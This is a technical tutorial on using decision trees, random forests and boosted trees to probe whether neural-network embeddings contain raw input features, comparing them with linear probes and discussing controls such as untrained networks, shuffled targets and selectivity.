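A linear probe's predictions change at a constant rate along each coordinate. Suppose a coordinate $z$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the raw feature equals $|z|$. The best-fitting line is flat because the fall on the left cancels the rise on the right, so a linear probe has an $R^2$ of 0. A tree with four equal leaves predicts 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 from left to right and has an $R^2$ of 0.75. If a feature instead jumps from 0 to 1 halfway along an evenly spread coordinate, a tree recovers it exactly with one split, while the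 best linear probe has an $R^2$ of 0.75.

Angles often produce such curves. Suppose an embedding contains the sine and cosine of the wind direction, and the probe has to predict the direction in degrees. If the directions are spread evenly around the circle, no linear probe can score above $6/\pi^2$, or about 0.61. Carbonneau and colleagues ran a test of this kind with four angles, each with ten possible values. They rated how well each probe recovered the angles on a scale from 0 to 1. Lasso (a linear probe with a penalty that pushes weak weights to zero) scored 0.6, and a random forest scored 1.0.

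Rescaling the coordinates doesn't affect a decision tree's choice of splits. The fitting algorithm uses only the order of the cases along each coordinate, so multiplying a coordinate by 1,000 or replacing positive values with their logarithms leaves the same splits available. A linear probe that penalises large weights does depend on scale, because a coordinate with tiny values needs a large weight. Experimenters usually standardise the coordinates first, but this doesn't make a curved relation linear. When Carbonneau and colleagues changed the relation between factor and coordinate from a straight line towards a steep tangent curve, the scores based on linear regression fell, although each coordinate still determined its factor completely.

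Depth gives the experimenter a simple control over capacity. A deeper tree can make finer predictions but has fewer cases to average in each leaf. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, proved a limit that contains both effects. For a tree with $L$ leaves and $n$ training cases, the expected squared distance from the best possible prediction is at least

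$$\text{average variance within leaves} + \frac{L\sigma^2}{2n},$$

where the first term is the variance of the best prediction inside each leaf, and $\sigma^2$ is the part of the feature's variance that the embedding cannot predict. With 10,000 training cases, going from 8 leaves to 1,024 raises the second term from 0.04% of $\sigma^2$ to about 5%. The proof assumes that one sample determines the splits and a separate one supplies the averages. An ordinary tree uses the same cases for both, which usually makes overfitting worse.

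A small tree is also easy to read. A tree with eight leaves has seven splits, so it uses at most seven of the 64 coordinates in the rainfall network's embedding, and a person can follow any prediction by hand. A linear probe, by contrast, normally gives every coordinate some weight.

### One tree, a forest or boosted trees

A random forest reduces the high variance of single trees by averaging many of them, each fitted to a random sample of the cases. Most versions also consider only a random subset of the coordinates at each split, so that the trees differ more. If the predictions of single trees have variance $s^2$ across training samples, and any two trees have correlation $\rho$, the average of $B$ trees has variance

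$$\rho s^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)s^2}{B}.$$

If the predictions of any two trees have a correlation of 0.3, averaging a hundred trees reduces the variance to 31% of a single tree's. Adding more trees hardly helps, because the correlation keeps the variance from falling below 30%. The average is also much harder to read than a single tree, since a hundred trees of depth 10 can have 100,000 leaves between them.

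Carbonneau and colleagues consider the forest-based scores the best all-round choice for measuring disentanglement, partly because forests can handle both numbers and categories. They also note that forests need careful tuning and more data than simpler probes, and that they took far more computing time than any other method in the review.

Boosting adds the predictions of its trees instead of averaging them. The first tree predicts the feature, and each later tree predicts the errors that remain. A learning rate shrinks each correction so that no single tree has too much influence. The trees are usually shallow, and there may be hundreds.

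Boosted trees have many settings. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used the boosting library XGBoost as one of five standard probes on language-model activations, along with logistic regression, nearest neighbours, a neural network and regression on principal components. They tuned eight XGBoost settings, including depth and learning rate, by trying ten random combinations. Even with only two values per setting, there would be 256 combinations, so a boosted probe may score poorly just because the search missed the good ones.

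A forest or boosted model is better for measuring whether trees can recover a feature at all. A single tree scores lower, but it is the better choice when someone intends to read the splits.

### The cost of one coordinate at a time

All these methods split on a single coordinate at a time. Suppose the coordinates are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives each a variance of 1/12. If the raw feature equals one of them, a tree with $L$ equal leaves cuts it into intervals of width $1/L$. The variance within each interval is $1/(12L^2)$, so with enough data

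$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1/(12L^2)}{1/12} = 1 - \frac{1}{L^2}.$$

Four leaves are enough for a score of 0.94.

Now suppose the feature is the sum of $k$ coordinates with equal weights, so its variance is $k/12$. To predict it equally well, the tree has to cut every coordinate into $m$ intervals, which divides the space into a grid of $L = m^k$ boxes. Each coordinate still varies by $1/(12m^2)$ within a box, and these variances add up to $k/(12m^2)$. Therefore

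$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2} = 1 - L^{-2/k}.$$

A score of 0.94 still requires four intervals per coordinate, but that now means $4^k$ leaves. The table gives the scores for trees of different depths, assuming unlimited data.

| The feature equals | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 10 | Leaves for 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | 0.94 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 4 |
| A sum of 2 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.999 | 16 |
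| A sum of 10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1,048,576 |

A linear probe recovers the feature exactly in all three cases, using one weight per coordinate. For the sum of ten, 10,000 training examples would be too few to put even one in each of the million leaves.

Better-placed cuts would not help much. Tan and colleagues treat a tree as a compressed code for the coordinates, where the leaf number is the message and the variance left within the leaf is the distortion. Information theory sets a minimum number of messages, and therefore leaves, for a given distortion. For the sum of ten coordinates and a score of 0.94, that minimum is about 180,000 leaves, wherever the cuts go. Tan and colleagues attribute the problem to averaging within each leaf, which doesn't use the information in other leaves about the overall trend, rather than to the greedy choice of splits.

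Their main theorem covers any sum of smooth functions of $s$ independent coordinates, with some noise in the feature. The squared error of a single tree can then shrink no faster than $n^{-2/(s+2)}$ as the number of training cases, $n$, grows. With ten coordinates, halving that limit takes 64 times as many cases.

Boosting avoids much of this problem because it sums the predictions of its trees. One four-leaf tree for each of the ten coordinates gives a combined score of 0.94 with 40 leaves. A forest averages trees that are each fitted to the whole sum, so it gains less, although averaging smooths out the steps.

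Greedy splitting causes a different failure. Suppose a feature is 1 when two coordinates are on the same side of their midpoints and 0 when they are on opposite sides. A tree with four leaves could represent this feature exactly, but no first split improves the prediction, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing the right one. A linear probe also has an R-squared of 0 here.

The calculation assumes independent coordinates, which makes the tree look worse than it would in many real cases. If ten coordinates all rise and fall with temperature, a tree can predict temperature well from any one of them. The tree loses the most accuracy when each coordinate contributes different information.

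How often that happens depends on the network. Rotating two coordinates by 45 degrees turns a feature that equalled one of them into a weighted sum of both. An ordinary linear probe would make the same predictions before and after the rotation. The network's next layer usually begins with weighted sums, so it could also give the same result with adjusted weights. Training therefore does little to keep each feature on its own coordinate. Carbonneau and colleagues note that labels can enforce this alignment and some image compressors encourage it, but that most training without labels does not guarantee it.

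Trees do well on ordinary tables because each column has its own meaning. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) compared trees with neural networks on such tables, including after random rotations of the columns. It attributes the trees' success partly to the way mixing columns misrepresents the information in them. *Back To The Roots* (2023), a physics paper on detecting anomalies, predicts that boosted trees will get much worse after a random rotation while neural networks stay about the same. An embedding can resemble a rotated table, so you can't predict how well a tree will read it from how well the tree does on the raw measurements.

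Rahman, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Learning for Hyperspectral Images of Trees*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. They classified 81 pecan trees photographed from the air, using either 105 vegetation measurements or an embedding of 6,720 numbers. Decision trees and random forests were more accurate with the measurements, while a neural network, a support vector machine and naive Bayes were more accurate with the embedding. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the reliance of tree-based classifiers on single features. The evidence is weak, though, because all five classifiers did better with the embedding on a second set of 198 tornillo trees. The class labels also came from clustering each representation separately, so the classifiers were predicting different labels in the two conditions.

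### Outside the training range

A tree predicts averages of training values, so its prediction cannot exceed the highest of them. If the training stations never recorded more than 30 degrees, the tree cannot predict 38 for a station in a heatwave, even if the embedding contains the temperature exactly. A forest has the same limit. Boosted trees can go slightly beyond it because they add corrections, but their predictions also stop changing once a coordinate is past its outermost threshold.

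This can make $R^2$ negative even when the embedding contains the feature exactly. Suppose a coordinate is a copy of the feature, and the feature's values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the training set and from 1 to 2 in the test set. A fine-grained tree predicts about 1 for every test case. Its mean squared error is 1/3 and the test variance is 1/12, so $R^2$ is −3. A linear probe scores 1. Test values are more likely to fall outside the training range when the data is split by station than when it is split at random, so it helps to count them before blaming the encoder for a low score.

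New combinations of familiar values are less of a problem. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, trained networks and probes on images of teapots but left out reddish teapots seen from above. When they tested on the missing images, a forest's typical error rose from 0.09 to 0.15 for one embedding and from 0.13 to 0.31 for another, where 1 is about the error of always guessing the mean. The networks had not been trained on those images either, so part of the increase may come from the embeddings rather than the forest.

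### When changing the probe changes the ranking

In their main experiment, an early example of tree-based readout, Eastwood and Williams predicted the factors used to generate images. They rendered 200,000 small pictures of a teapot, varying its horizontal angle (azimuth), its elevation and the amounts of red, green and blue. They compressed each picture to ten numbers in four ways: principal component analysis (PCA), which is linear; a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to compress pictures and rebuild them; a β-VAE, a VAE under more pressure to keep its coordinates independent; and InfoGAN, an image generator trained so that its code can be recovered from its pictures. They then fitted a lasso and a forest of ten trees to predict each factor from the ten numbers, choosing the lasso's penalty and the trees' depth on validation data.

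Their error measure is the typical error divided by the factor's standard deviation, so $R^2$ for each factor is one minus the square of this measure. The table shows both measures averaged over the five factors.

| Embedding | Lasso error | Forest error | Lasso $R^2$ | Forest $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| VAE | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| β-VAE | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
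| InfoGAN | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

InfoGAN scores clearly best with the lasso, but both autoencoders score higher than it with the forest. Azimuth accounts for much of the change. The VAE's $R^2$ for azimuth rises from 0.63 with the lasso to 0.98 with the forest. The lasso score is close to 0.61, the limit for predicting an angle linearly from its sine and cosine, and Eastwood and Williams found coordinates that resembled sines and cosines of the azimuth. InfoGAN's lasso score for azimuth was higher, at 0.77, probably because one of its coordinates resembled a step function of the angle, which helps a linear probe handle the jump from 360 degrees back to 0.

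Eastwood and Williams concluded that the forest's error is probably the better measure of how much information an embedding contains, because it depends less on the form of that information. That is reasonable for these embeddings, since there were only ten coordinates and more than 140,000 training images. But a forest's score can also depend on form, as it does when the feature is the sum of ten coordinates.

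Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, extended the method to measure how much capacity a probe needs. They trained forests of 100 trees with maximum depths from 1 to 32 and plotted a *loss-capacity curve* of test loss against depth. They did the same for neural networks of increasing width. Two embeddings can reach the same final loss even if one needs a depth of 3 and the other a depth of 20.

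They summarise the curve in an *explicitness* score, which measures how easily a probe can extract the information. Let $A$ be the area between the curve and its own lowest loss, counted up to the capacity where it reaches that loss. With capacities from $\kappa_1$ to $\kappa_T$, a baseline loss $\ell^b$ and a best possible loss $\ell^*$,

$$E = 1 - \frac{A}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\kappa_T - \kappa_1)(\ell^b - \ell^*)}.$$

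For example, take the loss to be $1 - R^2$, so that the baseline is 1 and the best possible loss is 0. Suppose trees of depth 1 to 5 have losses of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.12. The loss is lowest at depth 4, and the three strips above that minimum have areas of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. Then $A$ is 0.75, the denominator is 2, and $E$ is 0.63. A score of 1 means the simplest probe did as well as any, and 0 means the loss fell in a straight line from the baseline to the best possible value.

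Explicitness should be reported with the probe's best score, because $E$ is 1 even when an embedding has lost a feature completely. Every depth then does equally badly, so the area is zero. $E$ also depends on the capacity scale. Measuring a forest's capacity by its number of leaves instead of its depth would give most of the weight to the deepest trees. Eastwood and colleagues tried linear and logarithmic scales and found nearly the same ranking of embeddings, except for raw pixels with neural-network probes.

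Eastwood and colleagues tested this weakness of trees directly on MPI3D, a set of about a million photographs of a robotic arm with seven known factors, such as the object's colour and the arm's rotation. They made an artificial embedding by mixing the factors linearly, with about an equal share of every factor in each coordinate. Both neural-network probes and forests eventually recovered the factors, with an informativeness of 1.0, where 1 means no prediction error. But explicitness was 1.0 for the neural networks and 0.72 for the forests, because a network with no hidden layer is a linear probe and could undo the mixing at once, while the forests needed depth. The forests probably reached an informativeness of 1.0 because they had 295,000 training cases and most of the factors take only two to six values.

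Forests did not always catch up. On Cars3D, a much smaller set of rendered cars, Eastwood and colleagues tested the 512-number embedding of an image-recognition network. Neural-network probes reached an informativeness of 0.88, but forests reached only 0.62, even with depths of up to 32. An experimenter who saw only the forest's score would have greatly overestimated how much information the embedding had lost.

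The ranking problem persists with current embeddings. In *TEmBed-T*, Poostforoushan, Vogel and Binnig (2026) tested five ways of embedding whole tables. They removed the column headers and trained probes to predict which of ten types a table belonged to, such as restaurants or events. The target is a category rather than a raw input, and the score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each type and averages the results across types. The table below uses their Markdown versions of the text-based models.

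| Embedding | XGBoost | Neural network | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing | 0.925 | 0.850 | 0.802 |
| Granite-R2 | 0.910 | 0.923 | 0.855 |
| GritLM | 0.906 | 0.938 | 0.876 |
| MiniLM | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.744 |
| HyTrel | 0.644 | 0.656 | 0.555 |

Hashing counts words, assigning them to 32,768 coordinates. It ranks first with boosted trees but third with the other two probes. Poostforoushan and colleagues write in their main text that the rankings are consistent across probes, but the detailed results in their appendix contradict this. The likely explanation, also given in the appendix, is that word counts suit the way trees divide the data. A single split on the coordinate for "menu" can separate many restaurants from everything else, whereas a language model's coordinates rarely have such a simple meaning.

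Hashing's lead with XGBoost is 1.5 points on 1,000 test tables, which could be chance, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for this task. Hashing's reported accuracy of 0.9358 is impossible on 1,000 tables, where accuracy must be a multiple of 0.001, so that result may come from a different test set. With the neural network, hashing falls nearly nine points behind GritLM, a gap that is harder to dismiss.

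### Which coordinates did the tree use?

Importance scores summarise how much a tree or forest used each coordinate. Eastwood and Williams describe a method that counts the splits on each coordinate, weighting each split by the number of cases it divides. Another method adds up how much each coordinate's splits reduced the squared error, or the Gini impurity if the target is a category. The scores usually sum to 1.

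A tree's importance scores become unstable when coordinates are correlated. Suppose coordinates 17 and 40 are nearly identical and both follow the temperature. At each split, the algorithm chooses whichever gives the smaller error on the training sample. Changing a few training cases could reverse the choice, so coordinate 17 might get all the importance in one run and none in the next. An importance of zero therefore does not mean a coordinate lacks information about the feature.

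Carbonneau and colleagues tested this with exact duplicates, repeating each factor in two or four identical coordinates. The lasso assigned importance to only one of the copies. Its compactness score stayed at 1.0, although the score should fall when several coordinates share a factor. The forest spread the importance over the copies, and its score fell to 0.7 with two copies and 0.4 with four. A forest therefore shows the duplication more accurately, but it also makes each copy look less informative than it is.

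The way importance is calculated can matter even more. Eastwood and colleagues used importance scores to measure, from 0 to 1, how far each coordinate specialises in one factor. On the raw pixels of MPI3D, forests with Gini importance gave 0.84, while neural networks with a measure based on how much each coordinate contributes to the predictions gave 0.22, even though both probes predicted the factors well.

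Researchers still use importance scores to label coordinates. Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, offer this as one of two automatic ways to match the coordinates of video, audio and time-series embeddings to factors. They warn that the matches may get worse if the labels are noisy. Their alternative swaps some coordinates between two examples, decodes the results and uses a separate classifier to identify what changed. This can find coordinates that matter only in combination, but it takes more computing and needs a decoder, which many encoders lack.

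*EmbeddingVis* (Li, Njotoprawiro and colleagues, 2018) also used tree importance, but in the opposite direction, from known properties to the embedding. It studied networks such as email contacts, in which each person or document is a node. For pairs of nodes, it used differences in measures such as degree (the number of connections) to predict the distance between their embeddings. A decision tree had a higher $R^2$ than three linear models on the 20% of data held out for testing. The study then multiplied each measure's importance by the tree's $R^2$. The result for degree was 71% in an embedding called struc2vec but only 0.3% in another called DeepWalk.

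Li and colleagues measured how much of the embedding's geometry a property explains, while a raw-feature test measures how well the embedding predicts the property. A feature might account for only 0.3% of the distances between embeddings and still be perfectly recoverable from one small coordinate. Their data also have a weakness that favours trees, because pairs that share a node are not independent. If training and test pairs have nodes in common, a flexible model can score higher by recognising those nodes.

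A simple check for a raw-feature test is to refit the tree on 100 resampled sets of stations and count how often each coordinate appears. If coordinates 17 and 40 keep replacing each other, they should be reported as a group.

### A tree beside a linear probe

Trees and linear probes fail in different situations, so it is sensible to report both, with the tree fitted at a range of depths. Both probes should use the same training and test cases. The table lists the usual explanations for each combination of results.

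| Linear probe | Tree | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High at depth 3 or 4 | One or two coordinates follow the feature in nearly a straight line |
| High | Low, rising slowly with depth | The feature is a weighted sum of many coordinates |
| Low | High | The relation is curved or has jumps, and involves few coordinates |
| Low | Low at every depth | The feature is missing, or in a form that neither probe can extract |

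Depths of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 cover the range from a single split to 4,096 leaves. Plotting the test score at every depth is consistent with the rule about using the test set only once, as long as the depth for the main result is chosen using only the validation data. If the score is still rising at the greatest depth, the tree has not reached its limit, and a forest or boosted model is worth trying.

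Trying more probes and reporting only the best does not necessarily improve results, even when the best is chosen on validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues started with five standard methods and added probes built on sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a large set of mostly inactive coordinates. The new probes scored best on validation data for 14 of 113 datasets, but the average test result got slightly worse.

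Fitting a tree to the linear probe's errors shows how much of the information the tree recovers was already captured by the probe. If the linear probe scores 0.70 for humidity and adding the tree's corrections raises the held-out score to 0.85, the tree has recovered half of the variance that the probe missed. If the corrections add nothing, a tree that scores 0.60 by itself has probably found only a rough, stepwise version of the same linear relation.

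## What should the score be compared with?

A held-out R-squared of 0.9 shows that a probe can predict a feature from the embedding, but not that training the network contributed to that. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used linear probes to predict properties such as weight and drug-likeness from a network's embeddings of 32,054 molecules, and found that training made little difference to the scores. The trained network scored 0.586 for drug-likeness, and a network with the same architecture and random weights scored 0.581. The untrained network came within 0.036 of the trained one on every property, and scored slightly higher for molecular size and weight.

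Three control runs help to interpret a score. Each changes one thing and then fits a new tree in the same way. Suppose trees with eight leaves give these results for temperature in the rainfall network:

| Input to the tree | Target | Held-out $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Temperature | 0.98 |
| Trained embedding | Temperature | 0.90 |
| Untrained embedding | Temperature | 0.88 |
| Trained embedding | Shuffled temperatures | −0.01 |

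A tree with eight leaves can't score above 0.98 even when its input is the thermometer reading itself. The trained embedding scores only 0.02 higher than the untrained one, so most of its 0.90 score comes from the architecture. The last row shows that the procedure doesn't produce good scores when there is nothing to find.

### The same probe on the raw inputs

A tree with eight leaves can make only eight different predictions. It approximates temperature best by cutting the temperature scale into eight intervals, which it can do when temperature is one of its inputs. If temperatures are evenly spread, this gives a score of $1 - 1/8^2 = 0.98$. Apart from chance and small losses from greedy splitting, no embedding can do better with the same number of leaves, so the raw-input score is a ceiling. This ceiling matters most for shallow trees. With two leaves it is 0.75, so a score of 0.74 would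 be close to the best possible.

This control also reveals problems with the data. If the test stations are hotter than any training station, the tree will do badly on the raw inputs too, so a low score on the embedding is weak evidence about the encoder.

When the target is not itself an input, the raw-input control shows how much of the score a probe could get without the network. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) probed the internal states of five language models and fitted a comparison probe to weighted word counts from the same texts. If word counts predict the target as well as the internal states do, the vocabulary of the texts may explain the result.

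### An untrained network

For the control, the experimenter builds a network of the same shape, gives it random starting weights, runs the same cases through it and fits a new tree. This control doesn't require the trained weights, so it was still possible in the molecule study, whose original weights had been lost.

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, describe a random-weights control for every probe accuracy they report. They probed transformers that make predictions from tables, using logistic regression to predict class labels rather than raw features. The control replaces the transformer's weights with random ones and refits the probe. The difference between the two accuracies is the part that comes from the trained weights rather than the architecture or the probe's capacity. Biloš and colleagues also compare each accuracy with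 the share of the most common class, which averages about 0.50 over their 49 datasets, and with the accuracy of the complete network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test their findings against a randomised network, not only against chance. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper gives a similar example in which a probe predicts the sentiment of film reviews from a language model with random weights.

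The trained network's score should be compared with those of several untrained copies, because a single copy's score depends on its random initial weights. If the trained network were no different from 19 untrained copies, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. The copies should be evaluated in the same way as the trained network, with tree depth chosen separately for each.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests comparisons with partly trained networks, networks with only one block randomised, and randomly rotated embeddings. Rotation is especially useful for the tree test because it mixes the coordinates without losing information. If the tree's score drops from 0.90 to 0.60 after rotation, much of the original score depended on the feature being aligned with a few coordinates.

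The gap between trained and untrained networks also depends on the probe. *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline* (2026) tested encoders of recorded movement with a linear classifier and a temporal readout. On one benchmark, training the encoder hBehaveMAE added 16.2 points with the linear classifier and 13.9 with the temporal readout. On another, it added 4.3 and 2.7 points, respectively. A second trained encoder, BAMS, scored 23.8 points below a simple training-free method when both used the linear classifier, but matched it when both used the temporal readout.

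A feature that scores 0.90 is just as readable when an untrained network scores 0.88, so someone worried about privacy should still take the score seriously. The comparison with an untrained network matters for claims about what the network learned.

### Why random weights keep inputs readable

A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Without the ReLU, 64 randomly weighted sums of four weather readings give 64 linear equations with four unknowns. Any four independent equations determine the readings, so a linear probe can recover them exactly.

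ReLU removes some of this information, but other units can make up for it. If one unit computes the sum $s$ and another computes $-s$, subtracting their outputs gives $s$ again:

$$\text{ReLU}(s) - \text{ReLU}(-s) = s.$$

A random layer is unlikely to contain exact opposites, but with enough units a weighted sum of their outputs comes close.

A tree does best when one coordinate closely follows the feature. The table shows how often random weights produce such a coordinate. It assumes 64 coordinates, each a random sum of uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, and no ReLU. The middle column is the typical squared correlation between a chosen input and the coordinate that follows it best.

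| Number of inputs | Best single coordinate | $R^2$ of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.64 on average |

With four inputs, one of the 64 sums usually consists mostly of temperature, so even a small tree can score well on an untrained network. With 100 inputs, no single sum is much use to a tree. The linear probe also loses information, because 64 sums can preserve only 64 of the 100 independent directions. For tables with many columns, an untrained network is therefore a much easier baseline to beat when the probe is a tree than when it is linear.

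Random layers can also make curved relations readable by a linear probe. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) use the classical result that a weighted sum of enough random features can approximate any target from a broad class of functions as closely as desired. In a simulation, they turned two hidden numbers into 256 random cosine waves and fed these to a small ReLU network. With random weights, a linear probe's $R^2$ for the two hidden numbers rose to about 1 once the network was about 100 units wide, which is narrower than many embeddings. From that width up, the score could not be used to tell the random network from a trained one.

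Language models with random weights preserve some information too. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in the raw coordinates of three models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the average detection score was 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights and 0.76 to 0.84 with trained ones. The paper attributes the random models' scores to similarities between the input embeddings that survive random projection. But few features were clearly detectable in the random models. None of the 175 features reached a score of 0.75 in two of them, and 11 did in the third. This suggests that training matters more for making individual coordinates readable than for keeping information in the embedding as a whole, although the paper tested only one set of random weights per model.

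### Shuffled targets

For this control, the experimenter shuffles the temperatures among the cases and refits the tree. A deep tree can memorise even shuffled training values, but its score on held-out cases should be about 0 or lower. A score well above 0 points to a mistake, such as test cases that also appear in the training data or an $R^2$ calculated with the wrong baseline.

A complete shuffle also breaks the link between temperatures and stations, so it can't show how much of the real score comes from differences between stations. Shuffling the temperatures within each station does show this, because each station keeps its own average. If the real score is 0.90 and the score after this shuffle is 0.80, most of the real score comes from differences in average temperature between stations.

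*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applied the same idea to language models. Its probes predicted whether transplanting a model's internal state from a chain of reasoning would lead to the right answer. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. As a control, the study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, with an average AUROC gain of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.

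*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used shuffled targets to score regression probes for geographical information. It repeated the shuffle ten times, averaged the errors and calculated the *probe error reduction*:

$$\text{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real targets}}{\text{error on the shuffled targets}}.$$

If the shuffled probe learns to predict the mean and the errors are squared, PER equals $R^2$. But overfitting the shuffled targets raises PER. Suppose a probe has an $R^2$ of 0.6, so its squared error is 0.4 times the variance. If the shuffled probe overfits and its error is twice the variance, PER is $1 - 0.4/2 = 0.8$. It is safer to report $R^2$ for both the real and the shuffled targets.

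### Control tasks and selectivity

The best-known probe control comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They argued that a probe is more like a craftsperson than a thermometer, because its score depends on both the embeddings and the probe's own ability to learn the task.

A probe that predicts parts of speech could succeed by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, without using any information about grammar. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains how to build a control task to measure this:

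1. Give each distinct word a random part of speech. "Walk" might become an adverb.
2. Relabel the whole dataset accordingly, so that every "walk" is an adverb, in the training and test sets alike.

A new probe then learns these labels. They have no grammatical meaning, so it can predict them only by learning which label belongs to which word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a probe is 97% accurate on real parts of speech and 92% accurate on random ones, its selectivity is only 5 percentage points.

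Hewitt and Liang found that linear and similarly simple probes predicted parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks and were more selective. The neural networks were more accurate at the harder task of predicting which words depend on each other grammatically. Restricting the networks made them more selective with little loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular restriction, often did not help.

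*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, interprets high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), however, selectivity and another test led to opposite conclusions. The paper's probing method was 74% accurate on random parts of speech, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't contain information about random labels. It can, because each label depends on the word, and the representation contains plenty of information about the word.

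The problem is worse for raw features, because the input often includes the identity of the case. Suppose the experimenter gives each weather station a random number and trains a tree to predict it from the embedding. If days from the same stations appear in both the training and test sets, the tree can score well by using the embedding to identify the station. The score should be about 0 when the test stations are all new, because nothing in the training data reveals their numbers. The control task is then mainly useful for checking that the split worked.

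### Controls applied to image networks

Spiridonov and colleagues combined random-weight and shuffled-target controls in their study of image networks. They used linear probes or small neural networks, rather than trees, to reconstruct each layer's own input patch.

They tested nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50, GoogLeNet, MobileNetV2, SqueezeNet 1.1, AlexNet, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B0. They also trained VGG16 and ResNet18 on each of two smaller collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for a total of 13 models.

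In seven of the nine ImageNet networks, $R^2$ started close to 1 and had dropped to 0.1–0.4 by the final layer, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position. In MobileNetV2, it fell only to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0, it fell to 0.49 in the second-to-last of these layers and then rose to 0.79 in the last.

Depth mattered less consistently than *effective compression*. Spiridonov and colleagues calculated this ratio by counting the principal components (independent directions of variation) that make up 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, then dividing by the number of outputs. Its rank correlation with recoverability ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 across networks. When the ratio was below 1, $R^2$ was close to 1 at any depth.

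Four layers in ResNet50 each turn patches of 1,152 numbers into 128 outputs, but their scores differ because their patches vary in different numbers of directions.

| Layer | Effective compression | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

To see what training contributed, Spiridonov and colleagues subtracted the score of a layer with random weights from that of the trained layer. Averaged over layers, the difference ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. It was negative in 10 of the 13 models, so their trained weights preserved less of the patches, as measured by $R^2$, than random weights did. In some networks, the difference varied widely between layers. SqueezeNet averaged −0.006, but the difference was +0.167 in layers that reduce the number of channels and −0.130 in layers with larger filters.

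This control randomises only the layer under test. The patches come from the trained layers before it, so comparing the trained and random scores doesn't measure what training did to those earlier layers. For example, the last layer of VGG16 scored 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100. Averaged over all layers, the gap between the two models was 0.124 with trained weights and 0.123 with random ones. The gap therefore came from the patches reaching each layer, not from how the trained layer processed them.

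Trained and random weights differ in many ways, so Spiridonov and colleagues also copied one property at a time from the trained layer to the random one.

| Copied property | Effect on $R^2$ | Models showing it |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that the weights combine (singular vectors) | Higher | 11 of 13 |
| Relative strengths of those directions (singular values) | Lower | 13 of 13 |
| How often each output is active | Lower | 13 of 13 |
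| Scale and shift applied after the weighted sums (BatchNorm) | Lower | 9 of 10 |

These effects can cancel out. In ResNet50, copying the directions raised the score by 0.035, while copying the strengths lowered it by 0.021 and copying the activity lowered it by 0.022. The overall difference between trained and random weights was −0.003. No single property explained the difference in every network.

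The probes failed both quality checks that Spiridonov and colleagues had set in advance. The checks covered 20 layers from five networks, each with trained weights, random weights and weights trained to reconstruct the patches, for 60 cases in total. The first check required $R^2$ to change by less than 0.01 in at least 80% of cases when the neural-network probe was made four times wider, but only 63% of cases met this standard. The second required the score on shuffled targets to be below 0.1 in at least 90% of cases, but only 58% passed.

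The first check failed only in layers with an effective compression of 1 or more. Wider probes kept recovering more in those layers, so the scores reported for them are lower bounds. The second failure is harder to explain. The average held-out score on shuffled targets was 0.107 for one probe width and 0.124 for a wider one. Spiridonov and colleagues treat this as memorisation, but memorising shuffled training targets should not produce positive scores on new patches. One possible cause is a baseline that uses a single mean for the whole patch instead of a separate mean for each number in it.

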